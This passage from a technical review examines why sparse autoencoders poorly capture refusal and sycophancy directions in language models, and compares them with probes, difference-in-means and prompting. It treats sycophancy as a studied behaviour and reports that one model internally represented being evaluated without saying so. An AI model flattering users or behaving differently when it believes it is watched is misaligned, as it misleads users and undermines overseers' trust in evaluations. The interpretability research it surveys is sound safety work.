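The evidence doesn't show that more than 90% of the dense vector is noise, because Wang, Wu and colleagues weighted each irrelevant latent by its average strength on sycophantic answers, not by how much that strength differed between the two kinds of answer. They would heavily subtract a latent with strengths of 10 and 9.9 on the two, even though it would contribute almost nothing to the difference. The subtraction changed the result on only 2 of 50 questions, and the full method beat the dense vector by 7. They tuned the full method separately for each trait, apparently on the test questions, since its reported score for another trait matches the best of the 25 settings they tried.

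The selected latents scored low on their own, which suggests that they missed much of what makes the dense vector effective. But the earlier method also selected latents differently, and nobody measured how closely its combination of latents matched the dense vector.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) gives two reasons why putting a dense sycophancy vector through an SAE can mislead. The vector is a difference between activations, so it is unlike the inputs the SAE was trained on. An SAE also can't give a latent a negative strength, whereas a sycophancy vector may partly consist of less scepticism or disagreement. A direct test can instead encode the sycophantic and independent replies separately and then subtract, which avoids both problems, although the errors of two reconstructions can affect the result. Kissane and colleagues used this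 kind of subtraction for refusal, and doing the same with sycophantic replies would show how much of the sycophancy direction the SAE recovers.

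## Why do sparse autoencoders miss such directions, and do simpler methods do better?

An SAE might represent refusal or sycophancy poorly because the concept is rare in the SAE's training text, is split across several narrow latents, is left in the SAE's reconstruction error, or is active too often for a sparse code. The SAE may also be accurate and the direction a mixture of concepts. Much of the evidence concerns related concepts, such as harmful intent in a request.

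### Rare concepts

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours the patterns that reduce the loss most. Suppose a pattern appears on a share p of tokens, and without a latent for it the reconstruction misses by a distance s on each of them. If every active latent costs λ, a latent that captures the pattern perfectly lowers the average loss by

p × (s² − λ)

With λ = 1, learning a weak pattern (s = 2) that appears on 1% of tokens lowers the SAE's average loss by 0.03. Learning a strong pattern (s = 10) that appears on one token in 100,000 lowers it by about 0.001, so training strongly favors the weak one.

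Kissane and colleagues gave this explanation for the advantage of chat-trained SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it while trying to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model did badly. Their developers had trained them on the chat model's activations, but used general training text formatted as user prompts rather than real chats. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to an ordinary linear probe.

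They also added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text, repeated a varying number of times, and in some runs reset some of the latents so they could learn something new. Neither change made a significant difference. If rarity were the only problem, repeating the relevant prompts should have helped. But results varied a good deal between training runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

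### One concept, many latents

The sparsity penalty can also split a general concept across latents. Suppose one latent represents harm and another represents weapons. A harmful request about weapons activates both, for a penalty of 2λ. If the weapons latent's decoder direction also includes the harm component, that latent is enough on its own and the penalty falls to λ. As a result of this effect, called feature absorption, the harm latent still looks like a general detector of harm but is inactive on requests about weapons.

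Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with such splitting. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data, but about 20 latents together could. On unfamiliar kinds of request, these small groups did worse than the ordinary probe. We would expect this if each latent covers only some harmful requests, because new ones may activate latents that the training prompts did not. Redundancy, such as the backup latents that Prakash and colleagues found in Gemma, would also spread a concept over many latents.

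### What the reconstruction leaves out

A linear probe on the full reconstruction can add the narrow latents back together, so splitting can't explain information missing from the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues tested for missing information by comparing probes trained on reconstructions with probes trained on the original activations. On the training data and similar test data, using reconstructions lowered the score by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar data, the drop was 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The reconstructions therefore keep most of the information about harmful intent, but the SAE error contains some that matters for unfamiliar requests.

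Variance explained is a poor guide to how many features an SAE misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The share of features recovered from a real language model could be quite different, but nobody can measure it directly without a list of the model's true features.

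### Signals that are nearly always on

A model might carry some signals on almost every token, such as an estimate of how agreeable to be. A latent for such a signal would incur the sparsity penalty almost everywhere, so an SAE might not learn it.

Yet SAEs do learn latents of this kind. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the part of the activations that these latents span and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no frequent latents. When they did the same with an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE still learned frequent ones. The frequent latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations and are not just a by-product of training the SAE.

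Many of the latents came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of an axis, such as the axis from contradiction to agreement.

The frequent latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could interpret tracked things like position in the text, parts of speech and the first letter of the next word. Others seemed to change meaning with the context. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. None of their categories was refusal or sycophancy, so this explanation has the least support of the four for those behaviours. It could easily be missed, though, because developers sometimes suppress frequent latents. Smith and colleagues did so with an extra penalty, which made the reconstructions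 slightly worse.

### Different seeds, different latents

Even if one SAE contains a good latent for refusal, another may not. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents between seeds. The same problem appeared in three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

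The other 70% may still be meaningful, because two SAEs could rebuild the same refusal direction equally well from different latents. Similarly, the vector (1, 2) equals both 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8). Seed dependence is therefore a bigger problem for claims about individual latents than for claims about the whole reconstruction. With another seed, Kissane and colleagues might not have found a latent as close to the refusal direction as latent 25840.

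### The direction may be the mixture

A difference in means may combine several concepts, such as danger, topic and phrasing. An accurate dictionary might then have a separate latent for each, and none would match the direction closely. The explanations above depend instead on the direction being a single concept that the SAE fails to capture.

In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, for example, only the harmless requests included questions. As a result, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. A mean difference would have included this component without revealing it. The smaller side effects of Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions also support this interpretation.

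Smith and colleagues think harmful intent may be a loosely defined label that depends on the values of whoever assigns it. If so, even a perfect dictionary might not express it as a simple combination of a few concepts. They acknowledge that this would make it surprising that linear probes work so well on unfamiliar data. The probes could have succeeded by combining several real signs of harm, since relying on accidental differences between two datasets should have made them fail there.

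Steering separately with the part of the direction that the SAE recovers and the part that it misses would help to tell the two readings apart. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the refusal direction was (2, 1, 0) and the SAE recovered (1.5, 0, 0). The difference is (0.5, 1, 0), and removing its overlap with the recovered part leaves (0, 1, 0). An experimenter could add each part to activations on harmless prompts and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length. It would also help to recompute the direction from prompts matched for topic and wording. The two readings predict different results:

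| Test | If the direction is a mixture | If the SAE misses part of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the latents related to refusal | About as many refusals as with the whole direction, and fewer side effects | Fewer refusals than with the whole direction |
| Add the part that the SAE misses | Few extra refusals | Many extra refusals |
| Recompute the direction from matched prompts | The refusal latents match it better | The mismatch remains |

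Adding the parts is a better test than ablating them, because backup latents can hide the effect of an ablation. The latents' weights should come from the SAE's own activations, not from a free fit to the direction. Both readings could be partly right, and the effect sizes would then indicate how much each contributes.

### Detecting a known concept

For detection, simple methods usually do better than SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tested conditions that might favour SAEs, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels. On average, logistic regression on the original activations did better in every condition.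 In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts for Gemma 2 models, similarly found that difference-in-means, logistic regression and asking a language model all detected the concepts better than SAE latents did.

The DeepMind test is closer to refusal. Smith and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Some requests were disguised, such as a harmless request to count the words in a harmful-looking text. The researchers then tested the probes on other datasets with new disguises, where the ordinary probe still had an AUROC above 0.999. They had expected SAE latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, but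 the SAE probes generally did worse.

This comparison slightly favours the ordinary probe, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove the question-mark problem before training the probe. It also tests whether the request is harmful, not whether the model refuses, and Zhao and colleagues found that those signals can differ. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study in which SAE latents were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, partly because the study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

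### Transfer to new kinds of question

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports a less one-sided result for answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information available. This is close to the refusals of unanswerable questions studied by Kazei and by Joad and colleagues. Heindrich and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 and SAEs with 131,000 latents. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, to select latents and train linear probes, then tested both on four other datasets.

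Two of these datasets show how differently the same concept can appear. In one, the model receives values for n and u and has to compute n × t, which is impossible because t is unknown. In the other, it must give the age of a person who is either a celebrity or someone with an unfamiliar name.

On SQuAD itself, the probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 at layer 31 and the best single latents about 0.8. The results on other data were uneven:

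- On another set of passages and questions, a few latents matched the probe.
- On the equations, both methods did well at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20.
- On the celebrity questions at layer 31, some latents did well and the probe did badly.
- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD could make both methods much worse.

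At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions, but a search on SQuAD selected different ones. They conclude that the usual search can fail even when useful latents exist. However, a latent that works on a single dataset might not represent answerability. For example, a latent that recognises famous people would be enough for the celebrity questions. Latents and directions for refusal and sycophancy should therefore both be tested on kinds of prompt that weren't used to choose them, because a high score on similar data is weak evidence of transfer for either method.

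### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* also tested steering. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency (f), following the instruction (i) and including the concept (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean

3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

which counts as 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A fluent reply that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, while an incoherent reply about the bridge scores 0. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents did worse than both, and also worse than difference-in-means.

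In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs can outperform simple baselines if researchers choose and label the latents better. The labels in AxBench came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma-2-9B's chat version to the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They changed several things:

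- They favoured latents that were active on posts with a tag and rarely active on other posts.
- They kept only latents that scored well on a measure of influence over the model's output, then the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.
- They chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one for all of them.
- They used sparser SAEs, with about 10 active latents per token.

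On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. They still did worse than prompting. In further tests, neither the sparser SAEs nor the influence measure made much difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement didn't come only from relabelling.

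Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, so the comparison with LoRA is not direct. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the Neuronpedia ones, perhaps because simple topics such as baseball are easier to include. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new labels.

The method also starts by finding the concepts that best match a latent, so it shows that SAEs can steer well when a good latent exists. But someone who wants to control refusal or sycophancy can't choose a different concept if the dictionary represents that behaviour badly. AxBench is also a limited guide to these behaviours, since a vector that makes the model refuse would probably score badly for following instructions.

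Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for deployed products. They see it mainly as a way to check whether a latent's label is right. If a latent really represents baseball, steering with it should make the model write about baseball.

### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that most negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. A researcher studying sycophancy, for example, can collect examples of it and compute a direction, or simply prompt the model. SAEs should be more useful for discovering unknown concepts. They can suggest which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents while doing addition. A difference in means can't do this because it needs two labelled sets of examples.

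The question-mark latent fits this argument, because Smith and colleagues weren't looking for it and doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But researchers can sometimes make such discoveries with simpler methods too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

Some weaknesses of SAEs also matter less when researchers use them for discovery. If a latent suggests that a model flatters users who mention their profession, researchers can test that directly, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same latent. But an auditor who finds no latent for sycophancy can't conclude that the model isn't sycophantic, because the SAE may have missed the concept or split it across several latents.

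Peng and colleagues cite increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, and don't claim that SAEs are useless for them. Researchers studying refusal and sycophancy have mostly used SAEs in this less favourable way, looking for latents that match a behaviour they had already named. The latents that Lee, Breck and Arditi found upstream of refusal are closer to discovery, since the researchers didn't specify in advance that a question about payment would involve latents for scams.

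### How laboratories changed their priorities

After its probing experiments and similar results elsewhere, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority (Smith et al., 2025). The team wrote that the field had probably invested too much in it. They didn't consider their own experiment decisive, and were more concerned that researchers had found so few cases where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. They still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, and linear probes for monitoring harmful requests with little compute.

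In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made a broader shift, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems and checking its progress with measurable tasks.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to explain models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Another is the need to investigate why models have behaved badly in real incidents.

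Natural language autoencoders, one of Anthropic's newer tools, replace the sparse code with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated, though its output didn't mention it. Training still rewards reconstruction, so the descriptions could also leave out concepts that are rare or contribute little to the activation.

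Other researchers have returned to neurons, the individual hidden units of a model's MLPs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are easier to describe than researchers had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) estimates that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on the seed of a separately trained dictionary, but a behaviour can still be spread over many of them.

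Anthropic is also still working on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and the May edition covers a way to use latents' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model. Better predictions of this kind would help researchers find useful latents that standard selection methods may miss, a problem that Heindrich et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen both encountered.
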